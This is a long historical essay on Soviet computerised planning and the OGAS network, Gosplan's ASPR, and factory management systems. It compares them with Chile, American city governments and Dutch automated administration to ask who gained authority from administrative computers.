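Having learned from 1965, the scientists now proposed organising the network by both region and ministry. Large shared centres would serve organisations in each area, and ministries and enterprises could have their own centres. Separate departmental systems, once an exception, would make up most of the network.

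| Design | Who would have run the centres | What the computers were for |
|---|---|---|
| Glushkov's group, 1964 | A new state committee | Managing the economy through one network |
| TsSU, 1966–69 | The TsSU, through its calculating stations | Collecting and processing information |
| Gosplan, 1966–69 | Each ministry | Helping ministries with their existing work |
| Compromise, 1980 | Shared centres alongside departmental ones | Supplying information to existing bodies |

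Besides the 200 shared centres, the 1980 design included 2,500 "cluster" centres for groups of organisations and 22,500 centres for individual organisations. The individual centres made up 89 per cent of the total. The estimated cost was about 40 billion roubles, compared with 5 billion for the first design.

Кутейников attributes the increase to the compromise. If a steelworks, a textile mill and a cement works in the same city each needed a computer for six hours a day, one shared machine could do all the work in 18 hours. But if the factories belonged to three ministries and each ministry insisted on its own centre, the state would have to pay for three machines, three buildings and three sets of staff. Some of the increase may have had other causes, though, since the two estimates were 16 years apart and may not have covered the same equipment.

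The ministries would have gained a good deal, since they would have owned most of the machines, seen their enterprises' results first and decided what to do about them. A shared centre might have worked out that a mill could produce more cloth, but the ministry would have remained free to ignore that finding. Кутейников describes the new OGAS as an information and computing base for existing state bodies, whereas the first had been a system of management. The scientists had given up most of what they wanted as planners, but they had finally proposed a network that the ministries could accept.

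The government approved the design. In December 1981 the institute's director, D. G. Zhimerin, and V. A. Myasnikov, who headed the science committee's administration for computing, signed the outline of a long-term programme to carry it out. That month Glushkov argued for OGAS again in *Pravda*, in the article "For the Whole Country".

### Why historians disagree

Historians broadly agree that different institutions pursued different goals for the project. They disagree about why, and about how much this mattered compared with the poor state of Soviet computing.

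In *InterNyet* (2008), Gerovitch treats the dispute as one about information and power. Even a technical-looking proposal about where to process figures affected who could question whom. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), he writes that each ministry built its own information system, incompatible with the others, and that officials used computers to protect their power. In Baltic Worlds, he says officials stalled the wider reform through endless reviews and revisions.

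Gerovitch's explanation fits the TsSU's conduct well. The TsSU stood to lose its special position if someone else processed the country's statistics, and it proposed a network in which it would do the processing itself. The explanation fits the Council of Ministers less well, because the 1964 design would have given the Council more information than it had before. Individual members of its Presidium might still have wanted to protect their own departments, but without the minutes, nobody can say how many did.

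Кутейников gives a broader explanation. He thinks departmental interest was the main obstacle, and that each body wanted its own system, connected to the national one as an autonomous unit. A minister could want this for the staff and equipment it brought, even if he had no secrets to protect. The strongest evidence for this view is that both the TsSU and Gosplan changed who would run the machines. If the main trouble had been a shortage of computers, they could have kept the 1964 design and begun with a few regional hubs.

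The price also partly supports him. The government refused a design costing 5 billion roubles and later approved one costing 40 billion, so cost was probably not the main reason for the first refusal. But approving a design did not commit anyone to funding it, and the state built only about a tenth of the planned hub centres.

*Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters 2009) attributes the failure partly to unregulated competition and fights over resources, in the scientific world as well as in government. This covers cases that Gerovitch's explanation does not, such as the Defence Ministry citing money when it refused to share its network. Peters's book, as quoted by Mamali, describes the Soviet economy as "hierarchical on paper and heterarchical in practice". In a heterarchy, several ways of judging what matters compete, and none clearly outranks the rest. Gosplan might judge a computer centre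 by how much it helped with the plan, the finance minister by its cost, and a ministry by its usefulness to the ministry's own factories.

Peters contrasts this with ARPANET, which he says grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research. The comparison is useful but a little unfair to Glushkov. The Americans wanted to exchange information between computers at universities, government departments and defence sites, and nobody had to give up control of an industry to take part. A single defence agency could also pay for ARPANET without first getting dozens of ministries to agree.

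Safronov (2022), in *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR*, disputes the idea that Soviet officials opposed computerised planning as such. He blames technical and organisational problems that were clear by the end of the 1960s, including weak machines and software. Older planners distrusted the computers, and the designers found it hard to turn planning into algorithms. Planners settled many questions by bargaining, but a programmer would have needed an exact rule for deciding, for instance, which factories should go short when steel was scarce.

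Plenty of evidence shows that the technical problems were real. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers. Even the newer machines of the 1970s had too little memory and poor peripheral equipment, and there were too few specialists to make full use of them. A network of this size would have been difficult to build even if every minister had supported it.

Safronov also finds that politics played a part, because each participant interpreted the project in the way that suited it best and wanted to lead it. He concludes that the main obstacle was "the lack of command in the command economy". The leadership could order everyone to help build a national system, but it did not put one body firmly in charge and make the others follow.

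*The Gosplan Automated Planning System* (Safronov, 2019) describes how Gosplan began with its own system, the ASPR, which it could build without involving other institutions. It also switched from talking about a single system to a unified one made up of separate systems. This gave its rivals room for their own projects and less reason to interfere in Gosplan's. Once the ASPR was running, Gosplan pressed the others to connect to it, so that the ASPR would be the core of OGAS. If Safronov is right, Gosplan wanted a national network as long as it was in charge. That is close to capture, though Gosplan could reasonably reply that the national planning body should lead a planning network.

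### What would settle the question

Кутейников and Safronov both describe institutions pursuing their own advantage, but differ mainly over what happened to the original idea. Кутейников says the TsSU and Gosplan abandoned it in the late 1960s, while Safronov says the aim of one nationwide system survived every revision. Both may be right, since officials could keep the aim in their documents and put off anything that would have required them to share control.

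Their sources may explain some of the disagreement. Кутейников relied heavily on the files of the science committee where Glushkov's group worked, and in those files the departments naturally appear as obstacles. For his study of Gosplan's system, Safronov interviewed former heads of its computing centre, who had good reason to remember Gosplan as constructive and its difficulties as technical. Both also used other archives, but a historian who spent years in the TsSU's files might give a third account.

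The objections that departments wrote in the 1960s would help decide between the explanations. Requests for fewer machines or later deadlines would support Safronov's emphasis on technical limits. If departments accepted the timetable but demanded control over their data, that would support Gerovitch, while arguments mainly about budgets would support Peters. Many letters probably mixed all of these, and an official who feared losing control might have found it more respectable to complain about the machines.

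A better test would be what people did once the technical problem was solved. After December 1978, at least five cities could exchange data. Records of what they sent each other over the next few years would show whether the link was used in planning or was only a demonstration. Gosplan wanted data from other institutions, so a similar test is whether it offered its own planning data in return. If it did, the dispute was largely about leadership, but if it refused, it was defending its power over information just as the ministries were.

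The closed files matter most for judging the leaders. Safronov's "lack of command" could mean that the leaders tried to put one institution in charge and failed, or that they never seriously tried. The records of the July 1965 meeting and the Politburo's minutes might show which, and whether Garbuzov's speech changed anyone's mind or the leaders had already decided.

On present evidence, the departments' self-interest best explains how the design changed between 1964 and 1980, because the changes consistently left them with more control. Technical weakness probably explains more of what happened afterwards, because the state built very little of the design even though it now suited the departments.

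### Why the government dropped OGAS

Even the compromise network, which the state had begun building only in the late 1970s, was far behind schedule by the mid-1980s. The average benefit from a hub centre was about 2 million roubles. If that was a yearly figure, all 200 planned centres would have brought in 400 million roubles a year, only 1 per cent of the programme's cost of 40 billion roubles. That cost also covered 25,000 smaller centres, and this estimate leaves out any savings from them.

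Meanwhile, personal computers were replacing large shared machines in the West. Under the Soviet design, a factory's engineers often had to rely on a computing centre run by other people. Many engineers did not know how the centre's computer worked and did not trust it. Small computers on their own desks could have solved at least some of these problems, but changing the design would have meant reopening a project that had taken 17 years to plan and finding more money during an economic crisis.

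Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also changing the economy that OGAS was supposed to serve. In January 1987 the Central Committee announced a "radical economic reform". A law of 30 June that year replaced enterprises' compulsory plan targets with state orders. Enterprises could sell anything they produced beyond these orders, plan their own work and make contracts with suppliers and customers. A mill's managers would increasingly decide what to make based on what people wanted to buy. Planners in Moscow therefore had less need to calculate the best output for every factory, and the government had less reason to spend billions of roubles on helping them.

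## Who gained when computers entered Gosplan and Soviet factories?

Gosplan and the institutes that designed its software gained the most from the separate systems that Soviet organisations built instead of a single network. Gosplan could prepare and send out its plans faster, and the institutes had years of paid work. Factory managers risked exposure if the computers held accurate figures, but most kept control of the data entered. There is too little evidence to say firmly whether workers gained.

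### What Gosplan's system calculated

Gosplan began work on its Automated System of Planning Calculations (ASPR) in the late 1960s. In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky describes its more than fifty subsystems. Some covered single industries and others covered matters such as labour and investment across the whole economy, while the top level put together the national plan. Kushnirsky led a modelling team at one of Gosplan's research institutes before he emigrated to the United States in 1979.

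Much of the work consisted of drawing up material balances. A balance for cement, for example, compares the expected supply from stocks, production and imports with the amounts that builders and other users want. If they want more than the expected supply, planners have to cut requests or find more cement. Making more cement takes more fuel, so a change in one balance leads to changes in others. Gosplan drew up more than 2,000 balances for the 1981 plan.

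The greatest improvements were in handling documents. Safronov (2021), in *Практики работы Госплана СССР в брежневский период*, draws on interviews with Vladimir Kossov, who worked at Gosplan from 1966 to 1981, mostly as deputy head of the department that assembled the national plan. The detailed five-year plan filled a stack of volumes a metre and a half high. Staff cut its tables into separate lines for each factory, put them in envelopes and checked that they arrived. The annual plans went out the same way. This took more than three weeks, so every year factories worked through most of January without knowing their targets. ASPR stored the plan as 1,500 to 2,000 tables and cut distribution time to three days. It also tracked calculations as they passed between departments, which made it easier to hold someone responsible for a missed deadline.

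Planners also used ASPR for some more ambitious calculations, such as comparing possible plans for future years with a model that divided the economy into 18 branches. But according to *ソビエト経済計画・管理の情報システム化* (Nakae, 1988), a Japanese study of Soviet planning systems, ASPR performed only about 1,100 tasks when its first stage ended in 1977, a tenth of the number intended. About 80 per cent of these were simple data processing. The number of tasks had risen to about 4,000 by 1982.

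In 1983 Gosplan tested a "central complex" meant to link the calculations of 37 departments. Only about a tenth of its tasks used mathematical models. Around two thirds of the tasks in the trial ran on small departmental computers, which were not connected to Gosplan's mainframe.

### Why older planners distrusted it

The interviews help explain the distrust that Safronov found among older planners. V. B. Bezrukov, who later ran Gosplan's computing centre, remembered a program that calculated the best routes for transporting goods. A senior planner agreed that the calculation was correct but said two of the roads would be useless because their bridges could not carry a cement truck.

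A programmer could have added the bridges if somebody had mentioned them. But planners passed on this kind of knowledge by word of mouth, and some of it disappeared when a planner retired without training a successor. Much of the value of Gosplan's chief specialists came from such unwritten knowledge. They knew every factory that made their product, who ran it, what equipment it had and how high a target it could meet.

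Grebnev, who worked lower down in the Gosplan system from 1970, when he joined as a graduate, until 1986, recalls in *Советская экономика* that many of his colleagues used an abacus until Gosplan closed. He thought each of them had a simple model of their own part of the economy in their head, and they had little patience with formal models. Departments also guarded their information and traded it with one another almost routinely. A common database would have left them with less to trade, which may have put them off as much as the mathematics did.

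Kushnirsky thought planners had good reason to be sceptical. Thousands of experienced people already checked one another's figures, and the advocates of mathematical methods had promised far too much. Planners took little part in designing ASPR, so the institutes spent a long time studying and describing how planning worked. When he reviewed some of the institutes' documents between 1976 and 1978, he found them poor, with parts not even ready for programming.

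He may have been a harsh judge of ASPR. At a 1973 conference he proposed starting with a central subsystem for the main national figures, and one of ASPR's leading designers told him there was no need for "inventions". Gosplan officially began work on something very similar seven years later. But ASPR's chief designer, Gosplan's deputy chairman Lebedinskii, admitted many of the same faults. His teams had solved problems separately without creating a common database, and staff still had to process some data by hand when it passed between subsystems.

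### Whether it changed decisions

ASPR seems to have changed few important decisions. According to Kossov, the Politburo made all the main economic choices, and Gosplan planned how to carry them out. Even the optimisation programs calculated the best way to do something the Politburo had already decided to do.

Baibakov, Gosplan's chairman, faced a similar problem that did not involve computers. The state subsidised meat, so producing more of it widened the budget deficit. At a meeting with Kosygin, he proposed ending the subsidies, but nobody there supported him. A better calculation of the cost would probably not have helped, because the leaders would still have had to accept higher meat prices.

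Gosplan's staff had some freedom over the details. The government's decree on the 1971–75 plan ran to 23 pages and the law to five, and no one formally approved the full set of volumes that made up the plan. Planners could therefore change a factory's target without changing either document, as long as the national totals stayed the same.

The planners also knew how to get their way with the officials above them. When a raw material was short, they would assign the whole shortage to the industry's most important factories, because ministers were much more likely to spend foreign currency on imports for those factories than for minor ones. A program designed to do the least damage to production might have left the minor factories short instead, which would have weakened the planners' case for imports.

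Nakae concludes that ASPR had almost no effect on centralised planning, and that its models of the whole economy supplied only additional information. The conclusion is convincing about how goals were chosen, but learning the year's target three weeks sooner must have helped a factory that would otherwise have spent January guessing what to make.

ASPR also gave Gosplan a reason to watch factories more closely. Checking whether factories had met the plan had been the ministries' job, but Gosplan took on more of it during the 1970s. Some of ASPR's designers wanted to use only the information that ministries passed on, but Gosplan chose to process figures directly from enterprises because it expected those figures to be more reliable. This would have given ministries less chance to make bad results look better before Gosplan saw them, although it is unclear how many enterprises sent data this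 way.

### Computers in the factories

An ASUP was a computerised management system for a single enterprise. The main Western account of these systems is the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote from published Soviet sources and Western research. It reports that 8.4 per cent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had an ASUP. About a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had one, so the systems covered a much larger share of production than of enterprises.

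The figure of 8.4 per cent is probably too high because it is based on a total of 3,672 systems at the end of 1985, which includes systems for regional organisations and general data processing. Nakae uses the same official statistics but counts only the 1,674 systems that belonged to enterprises, which gives 3.7 per cent. Кутейников's count of more than 3,300 enterprise systems by mid-1984 may also include systems that did not belong to enterprises. The estimate for large enterprises would also be too high if it is based on the total of 3,672.

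Most of these systems did accounting and prepared yearly plans. In the 1970s accounting took up 40 to 50 per cent of their calculations and planning about 40 per cent. They rarely calculated the best way to run the factory. By the mid-1980s many designers had settled for automating the existing paperwork.

Poor equipment was partly to blame. The most common mainframes broke down about once a week, and factories were short of terminals and disk drives. According to the CIA study, however, managers' incentives were a greater obstacle, and users had stopped naming hardware and software as their main concerns. That may be true of factories that already had a working system, but in 1986 the deputy director of the Academy of Sciences' computing centre was still complaining about an acute shortage of terminals.

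### Why managers hid capacity and padded requests

A Soviet manager's target for each year depended partly on what his factory had produced the year before. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tonnes but could make 120. If it makes 102, its staff receive their bonuses and the next target might be 105. If it makes 120, the next target might be 123, which is more than the factory can make, and everyone could lose their bonus. The manager therefore does better to produce slightly more than the target and hide the fact that the factory could make more.

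Kossov called it a cliché that planners simply added a couple of per cent to last year's output. He said they tried to expand the industries whose products were scarce. But Grebnev writes that planning for a new year started from the expected results of the current one. Both could be right, since planners could favour a scarce product and still use last year's output to set each factory's target. Either way, a manager who believed that a good year would bring a higher target had a reason to hide what his factory could do.

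Shortages also gave a factory manager a reason to request too much material. Factories had to request metals 125 days before the start of the year, but most did not receive their list of orders until about a month before it. Extra steel caused a manager few problems, while too little could stop production and cost everyone their bonuses.

Gosplan's own departments did the same thing on a larger scale. Those responsible for particular industries asked for more investment than they needed, because asking for too little could leave a factory unfinished. Kossov saw this as insurance rather than corruption, in a system that punished people far more for asking for too little than for asking for too much.

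Computers made it riskier for managers to pad their requests. If a manager entered a false figure for the steel in each product, the error would spread to other calculations and might conflict with other factory records. If he changed only the final request, an inspector could compare it with the rest of the database. When clerks did the sums by hand, a manager caught padding could sometimes blame a "calculating error".

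Managers also had more sympathetic practices to hide. They had to pay workers who were idle because materials had not arrived, and a well-connected system could show that they had produced nothing. Some managers reported part of next month's output early to make up a shortfall in the current month. According to the CIA study, automatic monitoring throughout a factory would leave its director "naked before his critics". Most ASUPs of the 1970s kept separate files for each function, so a factory could save some clerical work without exposing these practices.

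### A correct calculation and a wrong plan

Input–output analysis, which planners used to check that industries' plans fitted together, shows how one padded request affects other producers. The method starts with the amounts of each good that people and the state want for final use. It then adds what the industries need from one another to produce them:

x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here x is the total output of each good and d is the amount for final use. The table A lists how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other good, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

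Take an invented economy that produces only machinery (good 1) and steel (good 2), with final uses of 50 units of machinery and 20 of steel:

A = [0.2 0.3; 0.4 0.1], d = (50, 20)

The first column means that one unit of machinery takes 0.2 units of machinery and 0.4 of steel. The second means that one unit of steel takes 0.3 units of machinery and 0.1 of steel. Inverting I − A gives:

(I − A)⁻¹ = [1.5 0.5; 0.667 1.333]

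- machinery = 1.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 85
- steel = 0.667 × 50 + 1.333 × 20 = 60

The plan balances. Of the 60 units of steel produced, machinery production uses 0.4 × 85 = 34 and steel production uses 0.1 × 60 = 6, which leaves the 20 the planners wanted.

Now suppose the machinery producer says it needs 0.5 units of steel per unit of output, although it still needs only 0.4. The computer repeats the calculation with the new figure.

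| | True figure: 0.4 | Padded figure: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned machinery output | 85 | 89.5 |
| Planned steel output | 60 | 71.9 |
| Steel allotted to the machinery producer | 34 | 44.7 |
| Steel it actually needs | 34 | 35.8 |
| Surplus steel | 0 | 8.9 |

The computer calculates correctly from a false report, so the plan is wrong. The steel producer has to raise its output by a fifth, and about three quarters of the extra steel ends up as the machinery producer's hidden reserve. The rest goes into making additional machinery and steel that the country needs only because of the false report. The machinery producer's target rises by about 5 per cent, but its steel allotment rises by almost a third.

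Checking the arithmetic would not reveal any of this. Comparing the two producers' records would not either, because the steel producer would deliver 44.7 units. Someone would have to count the steel in the machinery producer's yard or know how much steel a machine requires.

An experienced official who assumed that everyone pads might cut each request by a fifth. This would bring a false request for 0.5 back to the correct 0.4. But it would also cut an honest request for 0.4 to 0.32, and that producer would run out of steel. After a year or two, honest managers would have good reason to start padding.

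Gosplan tried to collect real coefficients in 1972 and 1973 while preparing a 15-year plan. Each ministry had to report how much it needed from every other ministry per unit of output. According to Kushnirsky, the ministries' institutes took the amounts their ministries had requested and divided them by planned output. Padding in a request could therefore carry over into a coefficient that looked like a technical fact.

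Kushnirsky gives a different reason for the failure of this project. Whenever Gosplan changed a ministry's target, the institutes would have had to recalculate the coefficients, and planners decided that this cost too much. They also found the method awkward because it started with final demand, whereas they normally started with what industry could produce. Later models relied on coefficients from a programme involving dozens of research institutes, which probably made crude padding harder. But the institutes still needed figures from factories and would not necessarily have known which to doubt.

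### Barnaul and L'vov

The Barnaul Radio Factory had one of the country's best-known ASUPs. It sent its ministry accurate computer reports of the supplies it needed, but the ministry cut its requests anyway. However, if the ministry had accepted computer reports as proof, other factories could have entered false figures and used the print-outs to justify them.

Barnaul did benefit from its computer in other ways. Soviet publications reported that better planning inside the factory raised production by 7 per cent. The true gain may have been smaller, because these publications tended to print success stories and official calculations of such benefits were often unreliable. Still, a factory could plausibly improve its own schedules without persuading the ministry to send more material.

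The television plant in L'vov had a different problem. Its computerized production monitoring required supplies to arrive within minutes of when the factory needed them, but the supply system planned deliveries only to within three or four months. The ASUP was supposed to reduce lost working time substantially, but the losses barely changed. Managers could use the computer to see that an assembly line was waiting for a component, but they couldn't make the supplier send it sooner.

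The fishing industry came closer to a compromise, since trawler captains could use the computer without having to follow its plans exactly. The ministry let them choose plans that were 3 to 4 per cent better than the old method's, although the computer had found plans that were another 7 to 8 per cent better. Captains may have known things about a voyage that the program left out, or wanted to avoid a plan with no room for bad luck.

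### Managers and ministries

Managers gained most from computers when the results stayed inside the factory. The yearly plan of one Moscow electrical factory contained about four million data items. Preparing such a plan by hand could take six months, and recalculating it took another three or four, so a factory could hardly redo its plan whenever the ministry changed its mind. A computer let managers recalculate the plan when that happened and compare several versions.

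A computer could also help a factory negotiate with its ministry. The CIA study finds that ministries were becoming better at checking technical claims, so a factory increasingly needed detailed calculations to win larger supplies. Barnaul's experience shows that good calculations were not always enough. A manager with a computer probably had a better case than before, but the ministry still decided how much material he received.

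The ministries kept that power and gained more information. Most of the existing computer links ran upwards from factories, and ministries were building networks that would give them even more data. Some ministries used this information badly. In the oil industry, a ministry had to divide its targets among its enterprises although no enterprise could meet its share. In other cases, ministries insisted on plans that computer calculations had shown to be impossible.

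Gosplan's direct checks on enterprises might eventually have weakened the ministries, but planners still depended on the ministries for much of their information. Gosplan's industry departments also often argued for the ministries they were supposed to plan, so a ministry could lose some control over its figures and still have an ally at Gosplan when it wanted more money.

### The computing institutes

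The institutes gained most clearly. ASPR involved so many organisations that listing them took dozens of pages. Kushnirsky says that its designers treated their documents as covering only a "first list" of problems and never set how many lists would follow. The designers could keep revising the same work for as long as the money lasted. Gosplan had no programmers or analysts on its staff, so it could not easily do without the institutes.

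The enterprise systems paid well too. One large state organisation installed ASUPs at 1,069 enterprises between 1971 and 1985. From 1981 to 1985, an average system cost about 800,000 roubles, including 200,000 to 250,000 for design and programming. Design organisations had targets for the number of systems they completed, which gave them a reason to finish quickly and move on.

Nakae describes a survey of ASUPs in one branch of machine-building. Designers and users largely agreed on what the systems had cost, but the designers' estimate of how much the systems had reduced production costs was nearly twice the users' estimate. Designers wanted to show that their work had paid off, while factory managers might have understated the savings to avoid a higher target. The true figure could lie between the two estimates or outside them.

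### Clerks

There is no evidence in the record that the ASUPs freed as many office workers as the 1964 designers had expected. Some factories reported needing fewer clerks, but others found that accounting took more work than before because they had automated only part of it. Their staff had to prepare data for the computer while still filling in the old forms.

Bookkeepers in small organisations may have seen greater changes. During the 1960s many collective farms, service organisations and small local enterprises lost their bookkeeping departments and began to use central offices in nearby towns. These offices relied mostly on tabulators and calculating machines, so little of this change was due to computers. It is unclear how many bookkeepers moved with the work and how many had to find other jobs.

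Even in 1986, only 22 per cent of enterprises had mechanised their calculations from collecting the data to printing the results. Many clerks therefore kept their jobs. Some had probably switched from an abacus to a keypunch, but whether they preferred it is unknown.

### Shop-floor workers

The evidence about shop-floor workers is even thinner. Planners, designers and foreign analysts wrote most of the accounts of Soviet management computers, and they were interested in output and costs. The Soviet evidence includes nothing comparable to Zimbalist's survey of 40 Chilean factories.

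Nakae reproduces figures from a Soviet textbook on ASUPs which suggest that the systems cut spending on overtime by about a quarter, and that average pay rose by half a per cent for every 1 per cent rise in productivity. Less overtime might have meant more rest, lower pay or both. But the textbook gave these figures for calculating a system's economic benefits, so they are weak evidence of how anyone's working life changed.

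In the oil industry, computers calculated the best production schedules, but these had no connection with the official targets. Workers followed the targets because their bonuses depended on them. A more efficient schedule could have cost them money if it meant missing a target.

Grebnev and other Gosplan staff spent a day of voluntary labour at a bearing factory where automatic production lines recorded their own output and defects. Faulty bearings went to a workshop where people corrected small defects by hand. The bearings arrived at a steady rate throughout the year and, according to the workshop's reports, left at a steady rate too.

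Yet most of the workshop's staff managed to take their holidays in summer, when they wanted to work on their garden plots. During the rest of the year they corrected more bearings than they reported and stored the extras in side rooms. They handed these over in summer, so the figures stayed level while they were away. Grebnev believed that people did this kind of thing everywhere and at every level, but one visit to one factory cannot show how common it was. In this workshop, at least, the workers had found a way to choose their own holidays, and the automatic count could not detect it because the count stopped at the end of the production line.

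## Where does discretion go when administration is automated?

Chile and the Soviet Union are only two cases, and in both the state owned much of industry, so the projects' similarities may come more from state ownership than from computers. Researchers have studied similar shifts of authority in private firms, American city halls, Dutch government offices and the Australian welfare system. They found that different groups gained authority, partly because some compared superiors with subordinates while others compared rival officials, or clerks with the people who designed their software.

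### A model of who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled a superior and a subordinate who have to choose one of several projects. The superior has formal authority, so she can always overrule him. But some projects would be disastrous, and at first neither can tell which. Each can make an effort to find out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

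If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because a blind choice would be riskier. He then has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

Suppose that a new computer system gives the superior much better information. The numbers here are invented:

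| | E | e | Superior decides | Subordinate decides | Nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the computer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After the subordinate makes less effort | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Suppose the computer raises the chance that the superior is informed, E, from 0.2 to 0.7. The subordinate's share of decisions then falls from 0.40 to 0.15, although his formal position is unchanged. He also has less reason to investigate, since she will probably overrule him. In the model, he keeps working until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what he gains from getting his own way. This reward falls from 0.8b to 0.3b. If the chance that he is informed, e, then drops from 0.5 to 0.3, he decides only 0.09 of the time, and the chance that nobody is informed rises from 0.15 to 0.21.

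That is still well below the 0.40 of the first row, so in this example the superior has more control and the organisation is better informed than before. But the model assumes that whoever finds out learns everything that matters. Gosplan's route program used the correct distances but did not account for the weak bridges. If a subordinate who knows about the bridges stops speaking up, the loss is larger than the table suggests.

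Aghion and Tirole distinguish this effect from that of ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct. Closer checks on embezzlement or tax evasion make people behave better. A factory computer could have both effects on a manager, making him less likely to pad his request for steel but also less likely to look for a better way to run the plant.

A superior may therefore gain by knowing less. Taking on more subordinates leaves her less time to investigate each one's work, which gives them more reason to show initiative. In the model, the best size for a firm always leaves its head overloaded. A superior can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. Beer's recovery period was a similar promise to leave a factory alone for a while. If CORFO saw the results first, as Benadof said, managers had to trust officials who could already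 see the bad figures to keep that promise.

The Soviet case violates one of the model's main assumptions, that the superior and the subordinate gather their information separately. Most of what a ministry knew about a factory came from the factory, and managers often sent false reports. A computer could therefore process many more reports without raising E. Suppose a ministry thinks it knows enough to decide 70 per cent of cases itself, but in half of those cases factories have slanted the reports it relies on. The ministry then really controls only 35 per cent of cases, and the factories steer another 35 per cent without its knowledge.

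An extension of the model fits this situation better. The subordinate starts with information that would make the superior's search easier, and he can withhold it. He shares it only if the fraction of b he expects from her favourite project is larger than e, his own chance of finding out. If e is 0.5, he shares it when he expects 70 per cent of b from her choice and withholds it when he expects 30 per cent. A Soviet director who expected an honest report to raise his target was in the second position.

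The same reasoning may explain why Chile's telex network worked so much better in the October 1972 strike than in ordinary factory reporting. The officials who reported blocked roads and empty fuel tanks probably wanted the same thing as the ministers reading their messages. A factory manager had much less to gain from sending CORFO his daily figures. The machines were the same in both cases, so people's interests seem to explain the difference better than the technology does.

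### Computers in American city halls

The model does not specify which officials will get the better information. In American cities in the 1970s, it could have been professional managers, who could use computers to check on their departments; technical experts, who alone understood the machines; or elected politicians, who formally controlled the whole organisation. In *Technology and Urban Management*, Dutton and Kraemer had argued that top managers were gaining control over lower managers, staff and clients.

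They then tested that idea against its rivals in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979), using 1976 data from 42 cities that had more than 50,000 people and already had computers. Managers, mayors, councillors and planners filled in questionnaires. Six investigators also did case studies, in which they interviewed officials, read records and judged whether computing had raised or lowered each kind of official's influence. When two investigators disagreed about a city, they went back to its case history.

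Computing had changed at least one group's influence in about 80 per cent of the cities, but no group gained influence in all of them. Planners and top managers had each gained in about 27 per cent of cities, mayors in 19 per cent and department heads in 18 per cent. City councils had gained in only 5 per cent and lost in 20 per cent.

Who gained influence depended on who was already strong. Influence tended to shift towards the mayor where the mayor was powerful, and towards the manager where an appointed manager ran the city. In large cities, where departments had more independence, the departments and planners gained at the top manager's expense. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing usually reinforced the existing distribution of power, because the people who controlled a government also decided what its computers would do. They set out this view, which they called reinforcement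 politics, in *Computers and Politics* (1982), written with James Danziger and Rob Kling.

This evidence is limited because the investigators saw each city at only one point in time and had to reconstruct how influence had changed. Many officials also made little use of the machines. No kind of official generally used the data banks on population and economic conditions in more than about a tenth of the cities, so existing power relations may have survived partly because computers were not yet used enough to change them. The councils' losses fit the theory if councils were weak to begin with, but they also mean that elected representatives lost influence to unelected officials.

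In *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling (1985) report a larger survey of what local governments chose to computerise. They sent questionnaires to more than 700 cities and counties, and about 80 per cent replied. They listed 264 programs that at least one local government had used, and sorted them by whether they served the public directly and how much control they gave over citizens or employees. About 19 per cent of the listed programs served the public without giving much control, as a library catalogue does, but such programs made up only about 12 per cent of those that governments had actually chosen.

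Kraemer and Kling take this as support for reinforcement, since governments mostly computerised what they already did. The evidence for tighter control is weaker. Roughly half of the chosen programs did routine office work that involved little control over anybody, compared with 40 per cent of the full list. A payroll program may help keep a city government as it is, but explaining why a city wants one doesn't require a theory of power.

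The Soviet planning system fits the reinforcement pattern better than the Chilean one. Ministries and Gosplan decided which computers to install, and they chose systems that preserved their own positions. Kraemer and Dutton cite a 1977 study by the political scientist Erik Hoffmann, who expected computers to give Soviet leaders new means of pursuing their old goals. Chile's telex network also fits the pattern during the strikes, when it strengthened ministers who already had the right to give orders. But the theory is less helpful for Chile's factories, where workers, managers and the state were still fighting over who was in charge, because it cannot predict whose position a computer will reinforce when nobody's position is secure.

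### From the grants office to the software team

Studies of managers and mayors can miss a change among the officials below them. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two Dutch public services from when officials judged each case to when computers decided nearly all of them. They start from the idea of a street-level bureaucrat, a public employee such as a welfare worker or police officer who deals directly with citizens and has real discretion in applying the rules.

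Officials who awarded student grants once had a great deal of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they could give a girl less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

The office began using computers in the mid-1960s. Automating one step of the work meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules became more and more exact. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. Under a detailed new law of 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the case only if the student formally objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves, and the office could get their parents' incomes from the tax authorities.

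Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning. If the officer fined him and he refused to pay, a public prosecutor and then a judge would consider the circumstances. A new law in 1990 moved these offences out of criminal law. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

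Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems, who in their account include legal policy staff as well as software specialists. These designers had to turn vague terms in the law into exact instructions, which then applied to every case. For example, the designers of the student grants system chose an interpretation of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. A clerk who made the same mistake would have affected only the students whose files he handled.

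The change had advantages for citizens. A computer could not give a girl less because she knew how to sew, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies that found decisions followed the law more closely when expert systems fully supported them. In both Dutch cases, though, parliament rewrote the law as the agencies adopted computers, so some of the clerks' discretion went to legislators. It is hard to say how much the software alone would have taken away.

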